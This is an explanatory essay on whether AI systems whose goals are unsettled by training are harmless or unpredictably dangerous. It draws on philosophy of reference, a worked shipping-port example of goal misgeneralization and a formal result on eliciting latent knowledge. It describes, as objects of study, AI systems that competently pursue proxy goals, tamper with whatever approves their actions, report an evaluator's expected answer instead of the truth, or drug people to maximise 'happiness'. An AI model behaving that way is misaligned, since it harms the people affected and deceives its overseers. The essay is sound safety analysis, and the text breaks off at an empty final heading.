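# Whether AI systems with indeterminate goals are less dangerous or more unpredictably dangerous

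## What a goal is about, and five ways it can be unsettled

Much of the concern about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is that a highly capable system might end up pursuing a goal its designers did not intend, and that it could pursue that goal better once people were no longer able to interfere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) starts from this worry, as does much other writing on AI safety. The worry assumes that the system has a goal and that the goal is about something.

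Some critics doubt that an AI system's goal is about anything in particular. They argue that a system cannot pursue anything dangerous if its goals have no fixed link to physical things. Others reply that the lack of a fixed link is what makes the system dangerous, because a goal that training never settled can attach to something unforeseen in new conditions. Still others think a system can be safer if it treats its own goal as an open question.

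"Indeterminate goal" can mean at least five different things, and an argument that works for one may fail for another. Separating these meanings requires a few terms from the philosophy of language and from machine learning.

### Content, reference and grounding

Desires are about things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of wanting a mosquito to buzz off, a desire directed at the mosquito and at the possibility that it will leave. The encyclopedia's *Propositional Attitudes* says that the world satisfies a desire if and only if it comes to be the way the person wants it to be. The content of a goal is the state of affairs that would satisfy it. For a chess program this is checkmate, and for a cleaning robot it is a clean floor.

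Saying that a machine has a goal in this sense does not imply that it wants anything. For Shah and colleagues, a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view the system as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally. Philosophers often require more. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, for instance, argues that a system must have robust dispositions to act in order to have desires.

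Reference is the relation between a word or an internal state and the particular thing it stands for, as "Kyoto" stands for a city in Japan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) sets out two main accounts of how names refer. Descriptivists hold that a speaker has a description in mind and the name refers to whatever uniquely fits it. Causal theorists hold that somebody once gave the thing its name and later speakers borrow the reference from earlier ones along a chain of conversations. The causal account explains how someone who has only overheard the name "Feynman" can ask who Feynman is and be asking about Feynman.

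Grounding is whatever ties a system's symbols or internal states to things in the world, such as perception, action or causal history. To show why it is needed, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more characters, never to the things they name. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, pose the same problem for neural networks, which compute with lists of numbers rather than the symbols older systems used. They find five notions of grounding in the literature, including links between words and sensory images and links between one word and another. The relevant one here is what they call referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents.

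A camera does not automatically supply that connection, because an image is also a representation, and we still have to explain what makes it an image of a dog. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a system trained only on text may have referential grounding, and that one also trained on pictures may lack it.

Researchers still disagree about whether the words of a language model, a system that learns to predict text, refer to anything. Rhee (2026) reviews both sides in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Sceptics such as Emily Bender and Alexander Koller point out that a model trained only on text receives the form of language and never the things people use it to talk about. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen answer that the training text is more than form, because people wrote it while referring to things, and that a model can inherit the reference much as a student inherits the reference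 of "Napoleon" from a teacher. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that borrowing a reference requires an intention to defer to earlier speakers, which a system without intentions could not have. Rhee takes a middle position, that models have a limited, second-hand kind of reference that depends more on whole patterns of use than on single links from word to object.

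### Sixty-four rules in a port

The machine-learning terms are easier to explain with an example. Suppose a company trains an agent, a system that acts on its surroundings, to move empty shipping containers onto a barge. The agent registers three features of each container: whether it is empty, whether it is grey, and whether it is in the north yard. In the training port, every empty container happens to be grey and in the north yard, while every full one is another colour and somewhere else. The agent earns a reward for each empty container it moves and a penalty for each full one, and it soon makes no mistakes.

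Three yes-or-no features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. A rule assigns "move" or "leave" to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Training fixes the answer for two combinations and leaves six open, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the training perfectly. The company wanted one of these 64, which the table compares with two of the others.

| Empty | Grey | North yard | Training | Intended rule: move what is empty | Strict rule: move only what is empty, grey and in the north yard | Grey rule: move what is grey |
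|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | move | move | move | move |
| yes | yes | no | no example | move | leave | move |
| yes | no | yes | no example | move | leave | leave |
| yes | no | no | no example | move | leave | leave |
| no | yes | yes | no example | leave | leave | move |
| no | yes | no | no example | leave | leave | move |
| no | no | yes | no example | leave | leave | leave |
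| no | no | no | leave | leave | leave | leave |

Now the company sends the agent to a second port, where the empty containers are blue and stand in the south yard. The grey containers are also in the south yard, behind a fence, and are full of an industrial solvent that the port keeps away from everything else. A distribution shift is a change like this one, between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which it is used.

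Under the strict rule, the agent moves nothing. Empties pile up, somebody complains, and the company sends an engineer. Under the grey rule, the agent ignores the empties and carries containers of solvent to the barge as smoothly as it carried empties in the first port.

The second port holds two kinds of container that never appeared in training, so the 64 rules divide into four groups of 16. The first group moves the empties and leaves the solvent, as the company wants. The second moves nothing, the third moves both, and the fourth moves only the solvent. So half of the rules that passed training perfectly move the solvent.

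That half is not a probability. Shah and colleagues note that the rule an agent learns depends on the system's inductive biases (its built-in leanings toward some patterns over others) and on chance, such as the random numbers that set its starting state. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect systems to favour goals that are easier to learn than the intended one. Colour is easier to detect with a camera than emptiness, so the grey rule could be much more likely than one in 64. The port is also far simpler than any real setting. With a fourth feature, and training that still covered only two combinations, 16,384 rules would fit.

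The grey rule is an example of a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earns the same reward as the intended one in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) separate training situations that can expose a proxy from those that cannot. A situation cannot expose a proxy if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal, which is the case throughout the first port. A single blue empty in the north yard would have ruled out the grey rule and cut the 64 to 32. In practice, a rare example may not be enough, because real training stops at a policy that is nearly the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if revealing situations are a small enough share of the training, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still count as nearly the best.

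### Five kinds of indeterminacy

One way a goal can be unsettled is underdetermination by training, where several goals fit everything the system did in training equally well. The port agent is an example. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe the problem for a network that sorts photographs by whether they contain a stop sign. We can tell from training only that the network responds to some property that most of the positive examples have and most of the negative ones lack, and that property may be too complicated for any human language to express. Two networks trained on the same data can sort new photographs differently.

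This kind of underdetermination is a fact about the training. The finished agent may well have a definite disposition toward each of the eight kinds of container, in which case only one of the 64 rules describes it.

An observer's ignorance is a separate condition, though the two often occur together. Suppose the agent follows the grey rule and the manager of the second port has seen only the records from the first. The agent's goal is settled, but the manager does not know what it is and could learn a good deal by showing the agent one grey container full of sand. Langosco and colleagues needed extra tests of this sort to tell whether a game-playing agent was heading to the right or for a wall.

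Testing can reveal only so much about an AI system's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems grow more capable, since a system with the wrong goal may behave well because doing so is useful to it. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that an AI system might have contents with no human equivalent. An instruction never to injure a human being would then misfire, because the system would have no concept of injury to apply. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. If so, we sometimes fail to identify a system's goal because there is no fact about it to find.

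A goal is semantically indeterminate when there is no fact about which of several contents it has. A theory of content specifies, for each possible content, the condition a representation must meet to have it. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, defines such a theory as indeterminate if some representation meets the conditions for two or more contents at once. A representation that meets none of the conditions has no content, rather than indeterminate content.

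The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* takes the standard example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Some ocean bacteria carry tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north, and so downward into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Natural selection favoured the magnets for finding both north and the mud, so it is unclear which of the two they indicate. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead the bacteria upward to their death. This counts as an error by the bacteria if the magnets indicate mud, but not if they indicate the local magnetic north.

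The two candidates can be called admissible readings, meaning contents that the facts leave open. Bergman stresses that there can be few of them, so indeterminacy need not make every reading admissible, although Quine, Putnam and Kripke gave arguments for far more sweeping indeterminacy. For the port agent, semantic indeterminacy would be whatever remained open after an observer had learned everything about how the agent was built, how it came to be that way, and what it would do with every container. For instance, perhaps nothing settles whether the grey rule concerns grey paint or a certain pattern of light on the camera.

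Reference failure occurs when a goal names something that does not exist or that the system cannot find. Suppose a dispatcher orders the agent to take the empties to Berth 12, and the port has no Berth 12. "Berth 12" is then like "Santa Claus", a name that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, purports to refer. On the descriptivist account, the order still makes sense because the name comes with a description, even though nothing fits it. If a name means nothing beyond its bearer, it is harder to say what the order was about. Neither account predicts whether the agent will stop, ask, or settle for Berth 11.

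In the remaining kind, the agent's dispositions vary with context. An agent might move empty containers when the dispatcher's message is calm and grey ones when it is urgent. None of the 256 rules describes this agent, because none of them depends on the message. An observer could say that the agent follows a stable rule with the message as a fourth feature, or that it has no single goal. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives some support to the second description, since on its account a system without robust dispositions to act would have no desires. Dispositions can also change over time. Cappelen and Dever imagine loan-vetting software that can rewrite the scoring it uses to judge its own decisions, so that the property it looks for in an application keeps changing and the bank no longer knows what an approval means.

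### Wrong goals and lost skills

A distribution shift can cause two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the system loses its competence. The port agent would fail this way if the second port's cameras were mounted upside down and it kept driving into a fence. In goal misgeneralization, the system stays competent but pursues something its designers did not intend, as the port agent does when it follows the grey rule while still driving, lifting and stacking well. To help distinguish the two, Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system is also able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally define "able" to mean that a small amount of further training or a change of instructions would get the system to perform the task well.

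The strict rule doesn't fit neatly into either category. An agent that follows it keeps all its skills but stands idle in the second port, so it looks broken. Shah and colleagues look for cases in which the system does nearly as well as possible at some non-trivial task, and leaving every container alone would hardly qualify. A wrong goal can therefore be harmless, and an observer may be unable to tell a harmless one from a fault.

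The harm an agent can do depends on how it uses the skills it retains. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent which capably pursues the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas the only risks from lost capability are accidents due to incompetence. An agent that steers a crane blind may kill someone, but it won't find a way around a locked gate to reach the solvent, while an agent that follows the grey rule might. Shah and colleagues report an experiment in which an agent that kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal scored well below zero, when doing nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1.

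The remedies also differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of which outcomes are good. Improving the first model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the second is biased, improving the first can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong outcomes.

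Some writers think the distinction matters less outside the laboratory. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) says that the two failures are often hard to tell apart in practice, and that a wrong goal may often bring a loss of capability with it. Companies are unlikely to deploy a system that fails so visibly. This is reassuring only if the failure shows up before deployment, and the grey rule passes every test that the first port can offer. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that no known example of goal misgeneralization comes close to the degree needed for a catastrophe, that many of the examples rely on very simple systems, and that any current language model can explain what is wrong with those systems' mistakes. The objection about simplicity also applies to the port agent, which shows that a wrong goal can pass training perfectly and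 then do harm, but not how often a more capable system would acquire one.

### What the two sides are claiming

The claim that indeterminate goals are safer rests on semantic indeterminacy, with reference failure as a limiting case. If no fact settles which things a goal is about, or if there is no such thing, then supposedly the system has nothing to pursue. The claim of danger is about training, where the 64 rules leave everyone who has to rely on the agent in ignorance. In the proposal that an open goal can make a system safer, it is the system that is ignorant, since it assumes there is a fact about what people want but does not yet know it. Dispositions that vary with context might support either side, because they make a long and dangerous plan harder to sustain but also make a test harder to trust.

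Both main claims could therefore be true of different systems, or even of the same one. They conflict only if semantic indeterminacy makes a system's behaviour less directed, so that an agent whose goal has no determinate meaning would also fail to haul the solvent. Where training has left several goals open, it also matters how often the system ends up with a goal it can pursue competently and in a way that harms someone.

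## The case that a goal without fixed reference is harmless

The argument that an indeterminate goal is harmless has four steps:

1. To cause a catastrophe by pursuing a goal, a system needs a goal about the physical world, for example about people, power stations or its own hardware.
2. A goal is about particular physical things only if something grounds it in them.
3. A disembodied system, such as a language model trained only on text, has nothing that does this.
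4. So a disembodied system has no goal about the physical world, and cannot cause a catastrophe by pursuing one.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it does not cover the port agent, which has cameras and a crane, or a disembodied system that causes a catastrophe by accident or on somebody's orders. Coelho Mollo and Millière, among others, would also dispute the premise about disembodied systems.

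The four steps leave open what the system has instead of a goal about the world. On the no-goal version of the argument, it has no goals at all. On the no-target version, it has goals, but they aren't aimed at anything in particular. On the loose-plan version, whatever makes its goals indeterminate also makes its plans indeterminate, so it can neither settle on a target nor work toward one. Few writers who call AI harmless argue from reference. Most argue from consciousness, how computers work, or evolution, and an objection to one of these arguments may not apply to the others.

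### No goals at all

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *What Your Computer Can't Know* (The New York Review of Books, October 2014). Bostrom had warned that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. Searle answered that such machines would have no motivation, and so could not set out to destroy anyone.

Searle's answer depends on a distinction between what he called observer-independent features of the world, which exist whatever anybody thinks, and observer-relative features, which exist only because of people's attitudes. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives mountains and molecules as examples of the first kind, and money and marriage as examples of the second. Searle considered a machine's computations observer-relative. When a person adds 2 and 2, the adding is a fact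 about that person's mind, but when a pocket calculator does it, Searle wrote in a passage reproduced in *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), there are only electrical changes that somebody can interpret as adding.

On this view, a computer's beliefs and desires are observer-relative, just as its arithmetic is. Searle argued that a superintelligence would need a real motive to intend to destroy us, and that no motive is real without consciousness. He also argued that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of playing.

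This argument is about consciousness and hardly involves reference. Searle had come closer to reference 34 years earlier, in *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980), where he argued that running a program is never enough for intentionality, the property of being about something. His well-known illustration is a person who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word of the language. That paper concerned whether programs could have minds, not whether they could be dangerous.

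He also did not rule out conscious machines. He pointed out that an artificial heart pumps blood while a computer model of a heart does not, and said an artificial brain would likewise have to reproduce the causal powers of a real one. He thought this might be possible in some other material. His reassurance therefore covers computers that only run programs, and would not apply to an artificial brain with those powers.

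Searle anticipated the objection that behaviour is what matters. He agreed that behaviour is enough for many purposes, such as flying aeroplanes, driving cars and winning at chess. But if the worry is a malicious superintelligence, he wrote, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real", and if the inner processes are wrong, the resulting behaviour is "irrelevant".

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle had this backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Google had worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe, though nobody thought they were conscious. Hibbard also described failures that need no malice. A system might deceive itself about what it observes, or tamper with whatever approves its actions, which could mean tampering with people. Searle called behaviour irrelevant while discussing how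 to build an artificial brain. That is reasonable in context, since good behaviour would not prove that the builders had made a mind, but it doesn't follow that behaviour is irrelevant to the people it might hurt.

In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström grants Searle's view of the mind but rejects the conclusion that it rules out an uprising. Searle accepted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a duplicate would contain structures that do the job of desires, which Häggström calls "z-desires" (z for zombie). Chess programs already have them. A program that tunes its evaluation of positions by playing against itself may come to favour placing both rooks on the c-file, although no programmer told it to. It then moves its rooks there, and the opponent has to respond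 whether or not the program really wants anything.

Häggström thinks that a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips could form a z-desire to wipe out humanity in the same way. The chess example shows only that a preference nobody wrote into a program can arise and guide action without consciousness. A chess program needs to know only about chess, while a machine that meant to wipe out humanity would have to understand a great deal about the world. The example doesn't show whether a machine could understand that much if its goal had no fixed reference.

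The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, pointed out in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that Bostrom had already set aside the question of whether a machine could have "true intentionality". In a note to *Superintelligence*, he made no assumption about the answer and called the question irrelevant to the book. He was concerned about a system like Deep Blue that could rearrange the physical world as well as Deep Blue rearranged a chessboard. MIRI asks us to imagine being trapped on a giant board where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush people. Anyone there would care much more about which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about, and how good it is at doing so, than about whether it qualified as a chess player. MIRI's real example is the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost $440 million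 in 45 minutes in 2012 without any ill will toward the firm.

These replies show that "no real danger" does not follow from "no real motive", though Searle may be right that a computer cannot hate anyone. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a program whose code, on analysis, turns out to lead to the destruction of humanity. Learning that the program would also be conscious gives no reason to change that forecast, and presumably learning that it would not be conscious gives no reason either.

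Two more recent writers defend the no-goal version on other grounds. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote *Computers Don't Want* (2025) in response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat advanced AI as though it had desires. Fortnow thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, an idealised device that follows simple instructions, reads and writes to a memory and produces an output. He argues that such a device wants nothing. Its behaviour may be too complex for us to understand, but that is not evidence of desire, and behaviour that looks goal-directed is "a property of its training".

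This argument rests on mechanism and has no premise about reference or consciousness. One of Fortnow's readers asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computing. If they don't, the argument would show that people have no desires either. In an online supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a machine may pursue an objective doggedly without feeling determined. The port agent's grey rule is also a property of its training, and it still sends solvent to the barge. Fortnow cites Rice's theorem, by which no general method can work out from a program's code what its output will be like. The theorem is a reason not to infer desires from complexity, but it doesn't make certifying a program's safety any easier.

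In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry draws on evolution to argue that people use the word "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures have drives that persist across contexts, along with a sense of self and an urge to survive, whereas digital systems have narrow, context-dependent targets and no notion of self. A moth whose wings imitate something else really deceives predators, since the genes behind the pattern spread when the trick works. A language model that produces a falsehood has no such stake, so Boudry calls the result only the appearance of deception. He also cites the researcher Eric Drexler's observation that many AI products consist of dozens of models called up for brief tasks, with no lasting entity to hold an ambition.

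Boudry supports a modified form of the no-goal version, in which AI systems have targets but not drives. This is some reason to doubt that a system never shaped by natural selection would seek to dominate people as an end in itself. It is a weaker reason to think the system harmless, because pursuing even a narrow target can do damage. A reader of his essay objected that agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time and that this span doubles roughly every seven months. Longer tasks give a system more time to pursue a mistaken target, though they don't give it a survival instinct.

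### Goals with no target

The no-target version accepts that a system has goals, at least in Häggström's z-sense, but denies that they are about anything in particular. A language model told to protect a harbour would produce sentences about a harbour, but nothing would make those sentences about this harbour rather than another.

Venkatesh Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, comes closest to arguing that a goal without fixed reference is harmless. He argues that an infant learns to tell itself from everything else by sorting sensations that come from an actual world. An intention requires both a self to have it and a world outside that self for it to be about. Rao's examples of AI are the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, which learned from text and pictures gathered online. That material, he writes, "isn't about anything" in the way an infant's visual field is about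 the world. He concludes that a model trained on it cannot form a coherent self or world, and he compares talk of a superintelligent GPT to talk of a superintelligent shade of blue.

Even here, the argument from reference is only part of the case. Rao's premise concerns what the data are about, but his direct conclusion is that there is nothing it is like to be GPT-3, meaning that it has no experience. He thinks that talk of its intelligence or intentions makes no sense without experience.

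The premise that an AI system's goal lacks fixed reference is also doubtful. Rao describes the internet as a junk-heap that includes text people have written about the world, and Mandelkern and Linzen rely on such text when they argue that a model can inherit reference from its training text. Rao also accepts that a thermostat set to 68°F has a simple intention, which its owner has aligned with their own. A thermostat presumably has no experience, yet it heats one particular house because its sensor and boiler are there.

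A language model can acquire a target in the same way. Suppose the port replaces its agent with a text model, types in the day's list of containers, and wires the output to a crane. The model prints "4471", and the crane lifts container 4471. The number may have no meaning for the model, but the wiring still links it to that container, and any solvent inside moves too. A more general form of this objection, from the philosophy of language, is that one could reassign what every symbol in a system refers to without changing the system's behaviour.

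Some people who accept that machines lack reference don't conclude that this makes them safe. In *Machines (Humanly Constructed Artifacts) Cannot Think* (2015), the psychologist Arnold Trehub argued that machines cannot think because they have no perspective on the "worldly referents" of their symbols, which human readers supply. He did not discuss whether machines are dangerous. VanRullen believes that current models are not conscious because they lack truly grounded representations. But he thinks that the risk of extinction rises with a system's intelligence, meaning its ability to achieve goals, and to a first approximation does not depend on consciousness.

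The premise that a catastrophe requires a goal about the physical world has its own difficulty, though Müller and Cannon (2021) seem to favour something like it in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They ask how a program that plays chess brilliantly but knows nothing about the rest of the world, not even what chess pieces look like, could ever act outside the game and become a threat. They suspect that the usual argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that people will lose control relies on a general, humanlike intelligence, while the claim that an intelligent system might have any goal relies on a mere skill at reaching fixed goals.

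A forum reply, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, imagines a person who must win a game of Go to save everyone from torture. That person would think about bribing the opponent, staying alive to finish the game, and gaining power over anyone who could affect the result. The goal still concerns a board game, but the player thinks beyond the board because they know it is in a world with other people. Bostrom makes a similar point about a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. The digits aren't physical, but computing them uses physical resources. So a chess program's ignorance of the world protects us more than its narrow goal does, and a system trained on much of the internet lacks that ignorance.

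### The dangers the sceptics accept

None of these writers thinks AI is safe in every respect, but they mostly worry about what people will do. Searle found it easy to imagine robots that a conscious mind had programmed "to kill every recognizable human in sight". Levine, describing Searle's view in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, compares the misuse of computers to the misuse of fire and nuclear reactions. Fortnow worries about malicious misuse and misplaced trust. The Hedgehog Review takes a less reassuring view than Searle, and describes our existing habit of behaving as though computers had beliefs and desires as a greater danger than any future machine that really had them.

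The concession about killer robots is a problem for the no-target version. Such a robot has to pick people out from their surroundings, follow them and hit them. If it can do this on a murderer's orders without consciousness or real reference, it could presumably do the same because of a mistake in its training. The murderer supplies the motive, but the robot aims with cameras and software, which it has in either case.

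Other accepted dangers come from the technology itself. Müller and Cannon expect that badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage. Rao lists misread X-rays, a faulty update that disables whole fleets of cars, and trading algorithms that lose billions, and regards these as ordinary engineering risks. MIRI used a trading failure of this kind, at Knight Capital, to illustrate what Bostrom had in mind. The two sides agree about what happened there but disagree about whether the same sort of error could grow into a catastrophe as systems become more capable.

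Boudry goes further than the rest and would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, because millions of rounds of selection could give them the drives that present systems lack. He notes that a virus may not want to kill anyone and can still do great damage. This is sensible, but it also means that a system can cause serious harm without wanting anything, which is most of Hibbard and Häggström's reply to Searle.

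### Loose goals and loose plans

The replies to Searle all rest on the assumption that the system is good at what it does. MIRI states this assumption openly, noting that Bostrom's argument supposes that a mismatch between the code people intended and the code they wrote would not necessarily incapacitate the system. The loose-plan version is the strongest of the three because it contradicts this assumption.

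The argument is that a system has to plan with the same representations in which its goal is expressed. If nothing ties its representation of a valve to actual valves, the system cannot have a goal about valves, and it also cannot reliably find, turn or check one. Häggström's z-desires do not answer this argument, because a z-plan built on a confused picture of the world would fail just as a real plan would.

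Walid Saba makes a similar argument in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, but starts from truth instead of reference. To cause harm deliberately, a system must break its goal into subgoals and complete them in order. Before starting each new subgoal, it must know that the previous one is complete, which requires knowing what has become true in the world. Saba says language models cannot tell what is true, so they cannot carry out a harmful plan. He considers them harmless on their own, although people may be harmed by believing them.

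Saba was writing about GPT-4, which he describes as passive. Language models now also work as agents, and a coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. It may have no concept of truth, but the error message is a usable signal that a step has failed. The thermostat also gets feedback when the room reaches 68°F. Saba requires knowledge where feedback is enough, so his argument holds only for systems that get no reliable feedback on their actions.

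Sarah Constantin's *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* (2023) argued that nobody knew how to build machines that pursue goals coherently and persistently, partly because the machines' goals would not survive a change in their concepts. Her example was a chess engine trained on one representation of the board, which generally could not transfer its skill to another. One reader objected that engineers could easily connect the engine to a vision network and have it play from photographs. Another replied that this joins two systems with a translator between them, and that the engine alone still could not interpret a photograph.

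Constantin has since withdrawn the essay as written. In *Rethinking AI*, she now expects the industry to build fully intelligent minds sooner or later, though she still doubts that the models available when she wrote had real agency. She leaves open whether an AI with a rigid goal incompatible with human survival would be ineffectual in the real world because of that goal. That would be welcome news, but it doesn't address the loose-plan version, which concerns goals that are not fixed enough.

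Rao concedes that a system with an incoherent picture of the world might still behave in unpredictable and dangerous ways, but he says it would resemble a deranged person attacking someone with a brick, with nothing "super" about it. So the loose-plan version allows for accidents and even violence, but rules out a long campaign that adapts to resistance.

The link between grounding and competence can also be used against the sceptics. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Stuart Armstrong argues that grounding is a practical problem, which algorithms must solve to at least some extent. His example is an encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script, which no one could read without something like a Rosetta Stone. If he is right, an ungrounded system will be bad at acting in the world, as the loose-plan version says. But a system that acts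 well in the world must have solved the problem well enough, so the premise that nothing fixes what its goals are about no longer applies to it. The protection would disappear as systems became more capable, which is when people would most want it.

A defender could answer that the goal might stay indeterminate after the rest of the system has become competent. But this gives up the central claim that the goal and the rest of the system are indeterminate together. The port agent, for example, could learn to drive and lift over thousands of trips that don't settle which containers it should move.

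Experiments can test whether an agent stays skilled when its goal has no fixed reference. Experimenters can't vary semantic indeterminacy directly, but they can move a trained agent into conditions for which its training left several goals open, or give it a target that does not exist or that it cannot reach. The loose-plan version predicts that in both cases the agent will lose skill as its goal guides it less. In the second port it should misjudge distances, drop containers and abandon trips halfway. An unfamiliar port might confuse any agent, so the comparison should include one whose training did settle which containers to move, and that agent should cope better. An agent sent to the missing Berth 12 should wander or give up. Stopping to ask for help would be weak evidence, since a competent agent might do the same. The prediction fails if the agent delivers the solvent as smoothly as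 it once delivered empties, or if it picks a substitute for Berth 12 and gets past a series of obstacles to reach it.

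## The case that an unsettled goal makes failure harder to foresee

Those who think an unsettled goal is dangerous expect the port agent to do well at everything except choosing its containers. They argue that training underdetermines a system's goal, since several goals fit every case the system has met. But people build capable systems to use them in new cases, where those goals call for different actions. Whatever the system does there extends its goal in a way nobody chose. The designers may not notice that there was a choice to make, because the system passed all their tests.

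The argument works whether or not the system has real desires, so most of what Searle and Fortnow say does not count against it. But it requires the system to stay competent in the new cases, which would not happen if the loose-plan version is right.

### What a perfect training score leaves open

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the argument a mathematical form. It examines whether developers can train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things the developers cannot check. In one example, a system is trained to label code as correct or incorrect using labels from a human engineer, who is always right about the training code. The developers want the system to report whether code is correct. A system that instead predicted the engineer's opinion would do equally well in training, but it would label code as correct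 when a bug was too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The proof needs a little notation. Let U be the training objective, which scores what the agent does, and let Ũ be some other objective. Let σ stand for a set of conditions the agent might face, and S for all the sets of conditions available in training. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and an agent, on this definition, supplies a policy for every σ. Three definitions follow:

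- An agent is robustly capable with respect to an objective if, under every σ, no other policy would score higher on average than the agent's own. An agent can also be robustly capable on S alone.
- Goal-environment ambiguity between U and Ũ means that, under every σ in S, exactly the same policies are best for both.
- Ũ substantially diverges from U if, under some σ, every policy that is best for Ũ scores far worse on U than the best available policy does.

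In the code example, U gives one point for a correct label and Ũ gives one point for a label that matches the engineer's opinion. The two never differ in training, so the training is ambiguous between them. In a σ where every piece of code has a bug that the engineer would miss, the best policy for Ũ labels every piece "correct" and scores zero on U, while the best policy for U gets every point. So Ũ substantially diverges from U.

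An agent could be robustly capable with respect to Ũ under all conditions. Under every σ in S, its policy is best for Ũ and, because of the ambiguity, also best for U. The agent therefore gets a perfect training score, and a training method that may produce any agent with a perfect score may produce this one. But the divergence guarantees some σ under which the agent does very badly on U, and that σ must lie outside S, since the agent is perfect inside S. There the agent pursues the wrong goal with full competence, which is goal misgeneralization.

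The proof is short because the result follows largely from the definitions, and the definition of "may" is especially important. Friedl and colleagues say a method may produce either of two agents if it could do so for all the developers know. The result is therefore about what developers can rule out, and it gives no probability for the bad outcome. It also assumes an agent that stays perfectly competent in new conditions, so it cannot refute someone who doubts that training produces such agents. The agent in the proof has a definite goal, Ũ, but the developers cannot tell which agent they have.

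A stronger result holds under some technical assumptions. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own, because that answer earns the reward. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, honesty is not guaranteed if it would make mistakes elsewhere. These results apply to training methods that depend only on the agent's behavior. Friedl and colleagues hope that other researchers will develop methods that give feedback on what happens inside the system.

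### Wrong concepts and missing ones

The code example has a single rival goal that is easy to state, but real failures may be messier. Some researchers object that the term "goal misgeneralization" lumps together two kinds of failure. Suppose developers train a system to make people happy, and throughout training it cheers them up in ordinary ways. It might be aiming at something like happiness, but with a concept of happiness that differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough to bring those cases about, it might lock people in cells and keep them on opiates. Or it might never have aimed at happiness, and instead had a mixture of other goals that happened to produce cheerful, helpful behaviour until new conditions or abilities upset the balance between them.

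Human evolution looks more like the mixture. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it did so by giving them appetites for things like food and sex. When contraception became available, people used it. They had been acting on those appetites rather than on a concept of reproductive success, so their use of contraception did not come from stretching such a concept too far.

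The remedies differ too. If the system has the wrong concept of happiness, developers need to bring that concept into line with their own, even for extreme cases. If it has a mixture of goals, they first need to get it to aim at one thing. The mixture also seems harder to predict. Developers could in principle ask what a system with an odd concept of happiness would count as perfect bliss, but a mixture contains no single concept to ask about.

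A cleverer system could still fail in either way, because understanding what people mean by happiness does not guarantee acting on it. Language models can already explain why drugging everyone does not count as happiness, but they could still act on something else. One fair criticism of the distinction between the two failures is that it is a matter of degree, since a mixture of goals is also a wrong goal, though less tidy.

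### Carrying a goal from one model to another

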